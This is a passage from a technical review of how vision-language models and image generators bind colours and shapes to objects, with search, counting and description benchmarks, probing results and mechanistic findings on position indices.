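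### Telling a weak encoder from interference

If coarse detail causes the errors, they should depend on size, spacing and resolution, and a model should have little trouble with large, well-separated objects, even when they share colours. Enlarging the display, a control for resolution used in visual search, should remove most of the errors. Swaps between distant objects would instead point to interference. Both explanations predict errors when objects are so small that they fall into the same token.

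Contrastive training is harder to distinguish from interference as an explanation, because both lead to a code dominated by reusable features and both predict swaps that recombine features in the scene. The two explanations differ on how avoidable the swaps are. If the training objective is at fault, a better-trained encoder should remove them without hurting generalization, as in the two-object models of Uselis and colleagues. Replacing the encoder while keeping the same language model should also change the errors, and the patch tokens of a poor encoder should not encode which features belong to which object.

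Handling objects one at a time can help under either account, depending on how the model does it. Cropping each object into its own image runs the encoder again, with more patches for each object and nothing else nearby, so an improvement from cropping could be due to either a weak encoder or interference. A model that points to each object in turn reads the same image tokens every time, so an improvement from pointing alone would be evidence that those tokens already contained the pairing of features with objects.

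## Do errors follow shared features, or only the number of objects?

All three accounts predict more mistakes in crowded images, so a useful test keeps the number of objects fixed and checks whether models make more mistakes when the objects share colours and shapes. Campbell and colleagues tested this in 2024 with search, counting and scene description, and found that errors depended on the objects' features as well as their number. Most later studies support this, but they also suggest that shared features cause mistakes in several ways, and that some of these mistakes aren't binding errors.

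### Searching for one object among many

Campbell and colleagues gave GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 four sets of 1,000 images, two with flat shapes and two with rendered three-dimensional scenes. Each image had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half also contained the target. The flat images used the searches described earlier, a feature search for a green circle and a conjunction search for a green L. In the rendered scenes, the target was a red sphere. The distractors were green spheres in feature search, and green spheres and red cubes in conjunction search.

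All four models got every feature search right, even with 50 distractors. In conjunction search they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and their accuracy fell substantially as the number grew. Guessing would give 50%. This evidently rules out the simplest version of the idea that only the number of objects matters. The feature search result doesn't depend on one pair of colours either. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did just as well when the colours changed from image to image and it had to say whether all the shapes matched.

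However, the two kinds of search also differ in the variety of their distractors. The feature displays contain one kind of distractor and the conjunction displays contain two, and Duncan and Humphreys' account of human search predicts that mixed distractors make a search harder. A cleaner test would put the green L among two kinds of distractor that share no features with it. Haputhanthri and colleagues' attention results, from displays that mixed related and unrelated distractors, favour shared features over variety as the explanation, but they concern one model and don't by themselves explain the other models' errors.

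Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, repeated the search task with images from Campbell and colleagues' software. They scored each model with the harmonic mean of its accuracy on images with the target, *a*, and without it, *b*, which is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A model that always answers "no" gets 0 on this score, whereas its plain accuracy would be 50%. Llama 4 Scout scored 0 at every set size on the flat images. The scores of the two commercial models were:

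| Objects | GPT-4o, flat | GPT-4o, rendered | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, flat | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

In Campbell and colleagues' design, every distractor shares exactly one feature with the target, in both the flat images of Ls and Ts and the rendered images of spheres and cubes. With 40 objects, GPT-4o scored 0.25 on the flat images and 0.89 on the rendered ones. Neither the number of objects nor the number of shared features can explain that gap. The most likely reason is that an L and a T consist of the same two strokes, while a sphere and a cube look quite different. The interference account can explain this if overlap is a matter of degree, as the sharpness parameter in the attention formula allows. A model with a coarse encoder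 would show the same gap, because small Ls and Ts are easier to blur together than spheres and cubes.

### Counting identical and varied objects

Campbell and colleagues tested counting with images of 1 to 20 objects that were all identical or differed only in colour, only in shape, or in both. Accuracy was very high up to five objects and dropped sharply from six. Overall, the models did best when every object had its own colour and shape and worst when all the objects were identical, with the other two conditions in between.

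The interference account predicts this order, but the errors on identical objects can't be binding errors, because swapping the features of two red squares changes nothing. Poor counting there must come from trouble telling the objects apart. Interference between overlapping codes could cause that trouble too, so the result supports a broad version of the account but gives little evidence about pairing colours with shapes.

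The prompt told the models to describe each object before giving a total, so the task did not test judgment at a glance. The descriptions also make the effect of variety harder to interpret. With ten different objects, they work as a tally, because a model can check whether it has already listed the purple star. With ten red squares, it has to write "red square" ten times and keep track of which ones it has covered. The difficulty of the identical condition may therefore arise while the model writes its list.

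When models answer without describing the objects first, variety has a less consistent effect. In El-Shangiti and colleagues' tests, varied colours helped slightly, but varied shapes badly hurt the strongest model. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for a concise count of black-outlined shapes, then repeated the test with random colours. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V improved notably with the colours, while Ernie 4.5 and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model got substantially worse. If overlap between representations were the main cause of miscounting, colour should have helped all the models.

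### Is counting reliable with one kind of shape?

On VLMCountBench, the benchmark built by Guo and colleagues, VLMs often miscount even when an image contains only one kind of shape. With 1 to 20 copies of the shape, the best model gave the exact number 60% of the time and the worst 26%. The better models were off by only about 4% to 7% of the true number on average, so most of their wrong answers were near misses. Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that VLMs count reliably in this setting, and the benchmark has become known for that claim. Reliable counting would contradict Campbell and colleagues, who found identical objects the hardest, but the rates of exact answers are too low to support it.

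Averaged over the eight models, accuracy fell from 45% with one kind of shape in the image to 40% with two and 31% with three. But each image had 1 to 20 shapes of each kind, so the average number of objects also rose, from about 10 to 21 to 31, and the results don't show which increase lowered accuracy. Still, accuracy fell only slightly when a second kind doubled the average number of objects, which suggests that adding a second kind has little effect on how well the models count the first.

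The distractor test of Alghisi and colleagues, described earlier, varied similarity and number separately. Accuracy dropped by 13.8, 19.5 and 20.8 points with 1, 5 and 9 distractors, so adding eight distractors to the first lowered accuracy by another 7 points. Replacing the least similar distractors with the most harmful ones lowered it by 9. On average, similarity mattered at least as much as number. InternVL3 broke this pattern, and so did Qwen2-VL, which lost the most accuracy with the least similar distractors.

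Newer models still usually miscount large numbers of identical objects. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on ten frames from each of 2,600 short videos. Each video contained 5 to 50 cubes or spheres of a single colour, and the camera turned, so some objects could leave the picture. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact number 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right on 95% of the videos with 5 objects but only 7% of those with 20, though it came within 10% of the true number on 70.5% of all videos. People who saw the same ten frames from a sample of the videos were right 90.8% of the time, so the objects can usually be counted from those frames.

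All the objects in a video had the same colour and shape, however many there were, so if difficulty grew only with number, accuracy should fall smoothly as objects are added. GPT-5.4's accuracy roughly did. LLaVA-Video-7B, however, was right on 95% of the videos with 20 objects, 43% with 30, none with 40 and 94% with 50. Five numbers made up about 80% of its answers, and it never answered 40. It scored high at 20 and 50 because those frequent answers happened to be correct. Izadi and colleagues' results show traces of the same pattern. On flat images, GPT-4o counted 18 objects correctly 1% of the time and 20 objects 13% of the time, while Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 0% to 14%.

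Neither shared features nor the number of objects explains errors like these, which fit the readout account better. A counting test of interference has to control for a model's tendency to favour certain numbers, because the model can appear accurate when the correct count is one of them.

### Feature triplets

Scene description tests binding more directly, because the model has to list every object with its colour and shape. Campbell and colleagues made scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 rendered objects. They scored each answer by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the model's list. They predicted that errors would increase with the number of feature triplets, which are sets of three objects where one shares its colour with a second and its shape with the third.

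In a scene with a red square, a red circle, a blue circle and a green star, the square and the red circle share a colour, and the two circles share a shape, so the square and the two circles form a triplet. The star shares neither colour nor shape with the others, so this is the only triplet. If a blue square replaces the star, any three of the four objects form a triplet, so the scene has four triplets.

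The models made the most errors on the scenes with the most triplets, both for flat shapes and for rendered objects. Errors also rose with the number of objects. Assouel and colleagues likewise report that VLMs make more binding errors on low-variety images, where objects share features.

Triplets and the number of objects are closely linked, however. Ten objects contain 120 sets of three and 15 objects contain 455, so a larger scene has far more chances to form triplets. A scene also has more of them when it draws on fewer colours and shapes. If a program picks each object's colour and shape at random, the average number of triplets is:

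| Colours and shapes to choose from | 10 objects | 15 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of each | 3 | 11 |
| 5 of each | 23 | 88 |
| 3 of each | 55 | 208 |

Campbell and colleagues deliberately varied the diversity of colours and shapes to get a wide range of triplet counts. So among scenes with the same number of objects, those with more triplets have less variety. These scenes are harder, which means the number of objects isn't the whole explanation, but the result leaves open why low variety is harder.

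Some of the errors may come from identical objects rather than swapped features. Ten objects drawn from three colours and three shapes must include at least two identical ones, because there are only nine combinations. With 15 colours and 15 shapes, identical pairs are rare. A model that lists one red square where there are two has omitted an object, but edit distance counts this the same as a wrong colour. Sorting the errors into swaps, omissions and inventions would show how much of the triplet effect comes from binding.

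### Triplets don't measure what a summed code loses

There is also a mismatch between triplets and the simplest form of interference. In the summed code, the model knows only how many objects have each colour and how many have each shape. The number of different object lists that fit those totals measures how much pairing information is missing. For scenes of four objects it comes out as follows:

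| Scene | Triplets | Lists that fit the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle, green star, yellow cross | 0 | 24 |
| Red square, red circle, blue circle, green star | 1 | 7 |
| Red square, red circle, blue circle, blue square | 4 | 3 |
| Four red squares | 4 | 1 |

(The last row follows the wording of the definition, which doesn't exclude identical objects.) The more triplets a scene has, the fewer ways there are to pair its features wrongly. A model that had only the totals and guessed the pairing would do worst on the first scene, where all four colours and all four shapes differ and there are no triplets. The models instead did worst on the scenes with the most triplets.

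So the triplet result counts against a literal summed code. It better fits the revised interference account, in which attention partly separates the objects but also falls on those that resemble the target. An object that shares its colour with one neighbour and its shape with another then picks up features from both. The result also fits the general claim that similar objects are hard to keep apart. Nurisso and colleagues' equations show that this difficulty doesn't require a code with reusable features.

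Izadi and colleagues repeated the description task, and their results show that many other things can affect the score. With flat shapes, GPT-4o's average edit distance rose from 0.70 for 10 objects to 3.32 for 20, and Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 4.38 to 12.29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 4.68 to 1.45, which would not be expected from either the number of objects or interference. Rendered scenes were much harder to describe than flat ones, with GPT-4o at 12.38 for 20 objects, although they had been easier to search. Izadi and colleagues averaged over scenes without separating them by triplets, so it isn't clear whether shared features account for the difference.

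### Which object does the wrong colour come from?

Edit distance doesn't show where a wrong feature came from. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces the source using 9,580 questions about 524 images, most of them from the web or existing datasets. Each image has a group of three to six objects of one class, such as a row of cars in different colours. The questions ask for the colour at a given position, the position of a given colour, the colour of the object next to a given one, or whether a statement about an object is true. A wrong answer counts as misbinding if it matches another object in the group.

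| Model | Correct | Wrong, matches another object | Wrong, matches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 7.5% |

In every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrong answers matched another object in the group more often than they matched none. Mixing up features between objects would produce this pattern, but the measure can overcount misbinding. When a question asks where the red car is, nearly any wrong answer names another car's position, so even a wrong guess counts as misbinding.

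Xu and colleagues also measured how many positions apart the target and the source of the wrong answer were in left-to-right order. In about 81% of the cases they could trace, the source was directly next to the target, which they take as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. But in a row of *n* objects, another object picked at random is a neighbour of the target with probability 2/*n*. That is two-thirds for a row of three, the size of most groups in the benchmark, and the average over all groups is about 60%. The excess over chance is therefore about 20 percentage points.

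Some of that excess may come from the questions. If a model is asked for the colour of the third car from the left and mistakenly reads the second, it gives a neighbour's colour because it got the position wrong. If it is asked "what colour is the car to the right of the red car?" and repeats "red", it also gives a neighbour's colour. Where the errors do reflect mixing between neighbours, a coarse image encoder and interference explain them equally well.

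The study can't show whether shared features cause the errors, because the objects in a group always belong to the same class. Testing this would require a comparison with mixed groups, such as a red car, a blue bicycle and a white van. If the models misbind colours less often in mixed groups with the same number of objects and the same spacing, shared features are responsible.

### Image generators

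Image generators start from a text that already states which colour belongs to which object, so their errors can't come from an encoder misreading a picture. If they fail in the same way as VLMs, that is evidence for a shared cause.

Campbell and colleagues tested four text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, and Google's Parti and Muse. They asked for 1 to 10 copies of each of 100 foods and animals and paid people to count the results. Accuracy was high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six, much like the VLMs' accuracy at counting. In a second test, the prompts listed several real-world objects with their attributes, and errors again rose with the number of feature triplets. The researchers excluded images with more than three unrequested objects, so the result covers only images that roughly matched their prompts.

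Counts have improved since then, but only up to a point. *Same Layout, Different Count* tested Qwen-Image, a generator with 20 billion parameters that uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to read its prompts. According to the people who counted the objects, *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) reports, these shares of its images had exactly the requested number:

| Requested | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
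|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 94% | 94% | 50% | 63% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 0% |

The percentages are all close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests about 16 images for each number requested, so the dip at 8 may be chance. The decline at higher numbers is too large to be chance. When the prompt asked for 20, 25 or 30 objects, the median image had about 15 or 16.

Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, offer an explanation for missing objects that depends only on their number. Suppose that a canvas has room for *M* separate objects and the generator puts each of the *n* requested objects in a random place. Two objects that land in the same place merge into one. The expected number of visible objects is then

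*M* × (1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ)

If each requested object lands at random in one of 100 positions, and objects that share a position merge into one, a request for 5 objects yields 4.9 on average, 20 yields 18.2 and 50 yields 39.5. The loss grows roughly with the square of the number requested and doesn't depend on the objects' features. Prompts that asked for a grid, which should prevent collisions, scored 0.45 on a scale where 1 means every count was exact, compared with 0.31 for prompts that asked for a scene and 0.32 for a random arrangement.

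Random merging doesn't fit Qwen-Image well, though. If objects merged at random, the count would level off at around 15 only if the canvas had room for about 20. Twelve requested objects would then all stay separate just 1.5% of the time, but Qwen-Image drew exactly 12 in 63% of its images. It seems to arrange a moderate number of objects properly but to have a limit on how many it can draw.

NumBench tests nine systems on requests for 1 to 100 objects, and all nine score lower as the number rises. FLUX.2 dev, an open model, scored 0.56 for 1 to 25 objects and 0.08 for 76 to 100. The best of five commercial systems stayed below 0.75 in the lowest range, although the OpenAI images date from early 2025 and came from DALL-E 3. When a prompt named two categories, FLUX.2 dev's score in the lowest range was 0.45. But a second category doesn't always lower the score. Bounded Attention, a method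 that keeps each object's attention within its own region, scored 0.64 with two categories and 0.62 with one.

The two-category prompts also separate miscounting from misbinding. If a prompt asks for three cats and two dogs and the image has five cats, the total is right. But scored by category, the cat count is off by two-thirds and the dog count by 100%, so the score is 1 − ½(2/3 + 1) = 1/6. Wadhwa and colleagues found such mistakes even with very small numbers. A generator asked for three ginger kittens and two grey ones may draw five kittens in the wrong mix of colours.

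For attributes, *SANEval* (2026) scored generators on whether each object had the colour, shape or texture that the prompt gave it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model and attribute | 1 object | 2 objects | 3–5 objects | 6–10 objects | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4.0 Ultra, colour | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana, colour | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| GPT Image 1, colour | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
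| Nano Banana, shape | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT Image 1, shape | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

None of these models scored above 0.67 on scenes with one object, where features cannot be swapped between objects. Much of what benchmarks record as poor attribute binding must therefore have other causes, such as the model failing to draw the requested attribute at all or the automatic scorer making mistakes. For colour, the further drop in score from one object to ten is fairly small in two of the three models. Only that further drop can reflect confusion between objects, and part of it may come from having more objects to draw.

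SANEval groups its prompts by number of objects, not by shared features. For image generators, the 2024 test with feature triplets is still the best evidence that shared features matter, but newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

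## Does the model hold which feature belongs to which object?

Errors linked to shared features could arise anywhere between the image and the answer. If the encoder's output doesn't indicate that the square is red, the language model can't retrieve that fact from it. If the image tokens do contain this pairing of color and shape, the error must come from how the language model uses them. Probes can show whether the tokens contain the pairing, and interventions can show whether the model relies on it.

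### Measuring binding in bits

Huang and colleagues measure binding with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. They count uncertainty in bits: if *N* answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ *N*. With *O* for the list of which possible objects are present and *Z* for the model's vectors, the binding information is

I(*O*; *Z*) = H(*O*) − H(*O* | *Z*)

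where H(*O*) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone looks at the vectors, and H(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

For their images of 18 objects, finding the first term only takes counting. Each image uses six of the eight colours and six of the eight shapes, and the test images cover 131 such selections. Within one selection, there are 8,058,525,440 ways to choose 18 objects that use all six colours and all six shapes. All of these are equally likely, so

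H(*O*) = log₂(131 × 8,058,525,440) = 39.9 bits.

The 131 selections account for 7.0 of these bits, and the pairing of colours with shapes accounts for the other 32.9.

The second term, H(*O* | *Z*), has to be estimated with a probe. For each possible object, the probe gives a probability that the object is present. Its loss for that object is 1 bit if it gave the correct answer a probability of 50%, and 2 bits if it gave 25%. The average loss, summed over all possible objects, can't fall below H(*O* | *Z*), because a probe can't extract more information than the vectors contain. So 39.9 bits minus this loss is a minimum estimate of the binding information, and a better probe can only raise it.

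The probe goes through the objects in a fixed order and receives the true answers for the earlier ones. These answers help because the objects aren't independent. Once 18 objects are marked as present, for example, the rest must be absent. Without the earlier answers, the loss of one type of probe rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

### Half in the summary token, nearly all in the patch tokens

Huang and colleagues applied this measure to DINOv2-Large, the encoder that learned from images without labels. The last column of the table excludes the information in the vectors about the features alone.

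| Vectors | Probe | Loss (bits) | Binding information (bits) | Share of all 39.9 bits | Share of the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 34.2 | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Four-layer network | 20.6 | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Patch tokens | Attention | 3.1 | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

For the four-layer network, a separate probe for features left 1.6 of the 7.0 feature bits unresolved, so the summary token contains 5.4 bits about features. Subtracting these from 19.4 leaves about 14 of the 32.9 bits that concern pairing, which gives the 42.4% in the last column.

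The linear probe recovered most of the features but almost none of the pairing. It can add up evidence for red and evidence for square, but it can't express that the two occur together. The quadratic probe can, because it multiplies the token's numbers with each other. Huang and colleagues then restricted the quadratic probe so that each detector multiplied a colour part by a shape part, with the same red part in every detector for a red object and the same square part in every detector for a square. This raised the loss by only 2.4 bits. The summary token therefore seems to hold most of its pairing information as a product of a colour part and a shape part, much like the code in the two-object models that Uselis and colleagues trained.

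The probe for the patch tokens works like a single attention step. For each possible object, it learns a query, scores every patch token against that query and takes the weighted average of the tokens. When the object was in the image, the highest weight almost always fell on one of that object's patches. This happened even though, with 18 objects in six colours, each colour appears three times on average. Sharing features therefore doesn't in itself prevent one attention step from finding the right object.

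The probe's task was easier than a language model's, though. The probe learned a separate query for each combination from about 39,000 images, whereas a language model has to build its query from the words "red square", including for combinations that were rare in its training data. The shapes were also plain and never overlapped. The patch-token figure is for DINOv2-Large only. Huang and colleagues also tested CLIP, the kind of encoder used in LLaVA-1.5, but with its patch tokens averaged into one vector.

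*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) also compares readouts of the whole image with readouts of one location. In one task, a probe must identify the colour and shape of a single target among distractors that share either its colour or its shape. The paper concludes, as its title indicates, that probes focused on one location recover the binding information. A poor score from a whole-image readout is therefore weak evidence that an encoder lost the pairing.

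### Occlusion, more features and higher resolution

Binding is harder for the encoder when objects hide each other. Huang and colleagues rendered three-dimensional scenes with four colours and three shapes and lowered the camera so that objects overlapped in the image. DINOv2-Large's vectors contained 58.7% of the pairing from the highest camera position and 45.0% from the lowest. The encoder doesn't cause all of this loss, since in the lowest views one object can hide another almost completely.

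They also tested CLIP with one to seven colours and one to seven shapes. With seven of each, specifying which colours go with which shapes takes about 48 bits. The share of this information in CLIP's vectors fell as the number of features grew, but far more slowly than the number of possible pairings rose. In the hardest setting it was still 47.7%. A version of CLIP that takes images 336 pixels wide instead of 224 reached 56.4%. On photographs with labelled colours, all three encoders scored between 42% and 46%.

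The encoder account predicts the gain from higher resolution. However, all these comparisons used the summary token together with the average of the patch tokens. They show how much information survives when an encoder compresses a scene into a couple of vectors, which most VLMs don't do.

### Which patches belong together

A single patch rarely shows a whole object, so the encoder has to group patches before it can meaningfully pair red with square. The probe of Li and colleagues, described earlier, takes the tokens of two patches and predicts whether they show the same object. It removed 64% of the baseline's error on DINOv2-Large, 38% on CLIP and 14% on an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, using the same measure as Huang and colleagues' results. Grouping therefore depends heavily on how the encoder was trained.

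Grouping also changes from layer to layer. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Early layers of DINOv2-Large grouped patches with similar surfaces, middle layers kept the individual cars apart, and late layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. The probe did best about three-quarters of the way through DINOv2-Large and two-thirds of the way through CLIP. A VLM that receives only the final layer's tokens may therefore get a worse separation of similar objects than it would from slightly earlier layers. Qwen3-VL also passes on vectors from intermediate layers, which could help.

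The encoder seems to use the grouping to some extent. In the middle layers, the probe's scores correlated weakly with the attention weights (0.16 to 0.20). When Li and colleagues shuffled the part of the tokens that carries the grouping, a separately trained program's score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. They say they have not established a causal link between grouping and performance on other tasks.

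The headline accuracy of 90.2% also hides a lot of variation. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, points out that two patches of one object usually lie close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal therefore measured how the probe's probability that two patches of the same object belong together changes with their distance *d*. It fits the curve

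P(*d*) = *a*e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

where λ sets how fast the probability falls and *c* is the level at which it stops falling. For CLIP, λ was about 7.6 patches and *c* about 0.42. The part that depends on distance has therefore dropped to 37% of its starting value at 7.6 patches and to 14% at 15. In one of the DINO encoders, the probe recognised 97.5% of the pairs in objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects covering 64 or more. Whether the remaining level *c* counts as binding depends on how often the probe also joins patches from different objects, and Singal finds that it does so more often when the objects are of the same class. The probe separated two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points less often than two objects of different classes. A control that only compared how similar the tokens were showed less than half of this gap.

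The limited range is unlikely to explain the failures on simple drawings, where a shape often spans only a few patches. The weakness with objects of the same class is more relevant, particularly to counting. On one collection of photographs, the gap rose to 27.8 points for objects of fewer than 24 patches, which suggests that the encoder has trouble telling apart small, similar objects in a row.

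One way to group patches is to follow outlines. People tend to see elements that form a smooth curve as parts of one thing, which Gestalt psychologists called continuity. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether vision transformers do the same. Their images contained two identical blobs on a plain background, so colour and shape were no help in telling them apart. They trained a probe like that of Li and colleagues on these images, then tested it on copies with each patch rotated or an object's patches shuffled. Both changes break the outline but keep the pixels. The probe regularly did better on the intact blobs, but it scored far above the 50.1% baseline on the altered ones, so the models also rely on cues such as the distance between patches.

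Tartaglini and Lepori then searched for attention heads that follow outlines. They slid one patch of a blob's edge out of line and measured how much its neighbours attended to it, compared with a rotated copy of the same patch. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended much more when the edge lined up, and largely the same heads did so for open curves and natural objects. Turning off the top five lowered the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, often more selectively than turning off random heads did. This partly explains how the grouping comes about, but it doesn't show that a VLM would answer worse without these heads, because the researchers measured only the probe.

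### A position index for each object

The evidence so far concerns image encoders, but a VLM's language model also has to keep track of which object the question is about. Research on text suggested how it may do that. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts that pair entities with attributes, such as people with the cities they live in. They proposed that a language model attaches the same abstract label, a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute, and answers a question about the entity by finding the attribute with the matching label. When they swapped the internal vectors of two attributes, the model still matched each person with the right city, because the labels moved along with the attributes.

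Assouel and colleagues found that VLMs use positions in the image as labels, which they call position IDs. An earlier version of their study described two sets of attention heads in Qwen2-VL-7B. The final version, from 2026, adds a third set that acts before the other two, and extends the analysis to seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families.

Take an image with an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, and the unfinished caption "There is an orange triangle and a". In Qwen2-VL, the model completes it in three steps:

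1. In layers 12 to 16, heads at the words "orange triangle" compare these words with the image tokens and bring back the position of the matching object, "left", without its colour or shape.
2. In layers 18 and 19, heads at the last word choose the position that the caption has not yet covered, "right".
3. In layers 20 to 27, other heads use "right" to look up the patch tokens at that position, and bring back "purple" and "triangle".

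The position index is useful for binding because it doesn't depend on the object's features. If it works, the model can distinguish the two objects even though both are triangles.

To find the heads responsible for each step, Assouel and colleagues copied a head's output from one run of the model into another. For the first step, they ran the same caption on an image with the two triangles swapped, so the orange one was on the right. They then copied a head's output at the words "orange triangle" into the run on the original image. If the head carries the position, the model now places the orange triangle on the right in the original run. The second step then picks "left" as the position still to describe, and the model outputs "orange" again. The model's preference for this wrong answer is its score for "orange" minus its score for "purple", and a head's effect is the change in that preference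 after the copy. If the model scored "purple" 5 and "orange" 2 before the copy, and 4 and 6 after it, the preference went from −3 to 2, an effect of 5.

The researchers then edited the indices directly, in realistic computer-generated images of two coloured animals. They averaged the heads' outputs to estimate a vector for each position, then subtracted the vector for the position of the animal the model was about to describe and added the vector for the other animal's position. The model then named the other animal's colour in more than 79% of cases, for each of the three sets of heads and all seven models. These results come from the best settings of the edit, so they somewhat overstate its typical effect. Still, noise couldn't produce the other animal's colour so reliably. The edit also shows that the language model uses the available pairing, which a probe can't show.

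Several further tests show how general the indices are:

- **Relative positions.** Assouel and colleagues placed groups of four objects in different parts of a larger grid, so the same central spot was sometimes the top left of its group and sometimes the bottom right. In the Qwen models, the index mostly followed the place within the group. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models.
- **Other tasks.** Indices that the researchers had estimated from the captioning task also improved answers to questions such as which colour is directly above a given object. This worked in all five models that didn't already answer nearly perfectly.
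- **Counting.** In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, turning off the 250 heads most involved in the three steps, out of 2,560, reduced accuracy at counting three to eight shapes to zero. Turning off the 500 least involved left it at almost 70%. Heads that matter this much may do other work too, so the test doesn't prove that counting fails for lack of indices.

It is less clear which image tokens store an object's position. Assouel and colleagues changed the stored position by editing the objects' own patches. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the encoder's output, the order of two coloured squares is spread over background tokens too. Exchanging the left and right strips of tokens, including the background, made the model name the wrong square. Both studies could be right, because the first intervened in the late layers of the language model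 and the second on the tokens that enter it.

Models may also use labels other than position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine language models on ten binding tasks in text. Position worked well for items near the beginning or end but became imprecise for those in the middle. The models made up for this with two other mechanisms. If VLMs have the same weakness, position indices alone could become unreliable in crowded scenes, but the studies of images have mostly used a handful of objects.

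### What happens to the indices when objects share features

Step 1 is vulnerable to interference because it must find an object by its features. If the image contains only an orange triangle, the model can easily match "orange triangle" to the right patches. If there is also an orange square and a purple triangle nearby, some of the attention goes to them, and the resulting index is a blend of several positions.

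Assouel and colleagues compared two kinds of image with nine objects in a grid. In the varied images, each object had its own colour and shape. In the low-variety images, the nine objects covered every combination of three colours and three shapes. The caption described eight of the objects and the model had to add the ninth. The position indices were weaker in the low-variety images, both at the words for the objects already described and at the last word, where the model chooses the next position.

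The models also made many more mistakes on these images. To try to correct these mistakes, the researchers replaced the output of the step-2 heads on low-variety images with the heads' average output from successful trials on varied images where the missing object was in the same place. In an earlier version of the study, they did something similar with Qwen2-VL-7B, but replaced the whole vector at the last word in layer 18.

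| Model and grid | Varied | Low variety | Low variety, repaired | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 3×3 | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, 3×3 | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 3×3 | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 3×3 | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 3×3 | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4×4 | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |

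This gap is better evidence for the role of shared features than the results with feature triplets. The number of objects is the same in both conditions, and no two objects in an image are identical, so the models can't lose points by omitting a duplicate. The varied images also require almost no binding, because only one colour and one shape in the image are missing from the caption, and a model can find each separately. The gap therefore shows roughly how much the need to pair features lowers performance.

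The repair is easier to overrate. The replacement vector encodes the position of the missing object, so the researchers gave the models part of the answer, as El-Shangiti and colleagues did when they pushed a model towards the correct count. The repair shows that choosing the wrong position causes some of the errors. But five of the six results recovered half of the gap or less, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B still named the wrong object in more than a third of cases when given the right position. The replacement may have been too crude, or the model may still confuse objects when it looks up their features in step 3. In the earlier version, Assouel and colleagues left open what exactly weakens the indices when objects share features.

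### How Qwen2.5-VL encodes objects, and where it looks

Interference in step 1 requires that similar objects have similar codes. Haputhanthri and colleagues' comparison of 16 coloured letters, described earlier, tests this. They showed the model one letter at a time at each of 81 places on a grid. For each letter, they averaged the vector of the patch containing it over all places, then compared these averages between letters. They repeated the test on two other models. The table gives the correlations with the two expected patterns.

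| Code | Match with compositional pattern | Match with conjunctive pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Perfectly compositional code | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Perfectly conjunctive code | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The last two rows use the same idealized patterns as the earlier calculation. In all three models, the compositional pattern fits better throughout the layers, although Gemma 3 fits neither pattern well.

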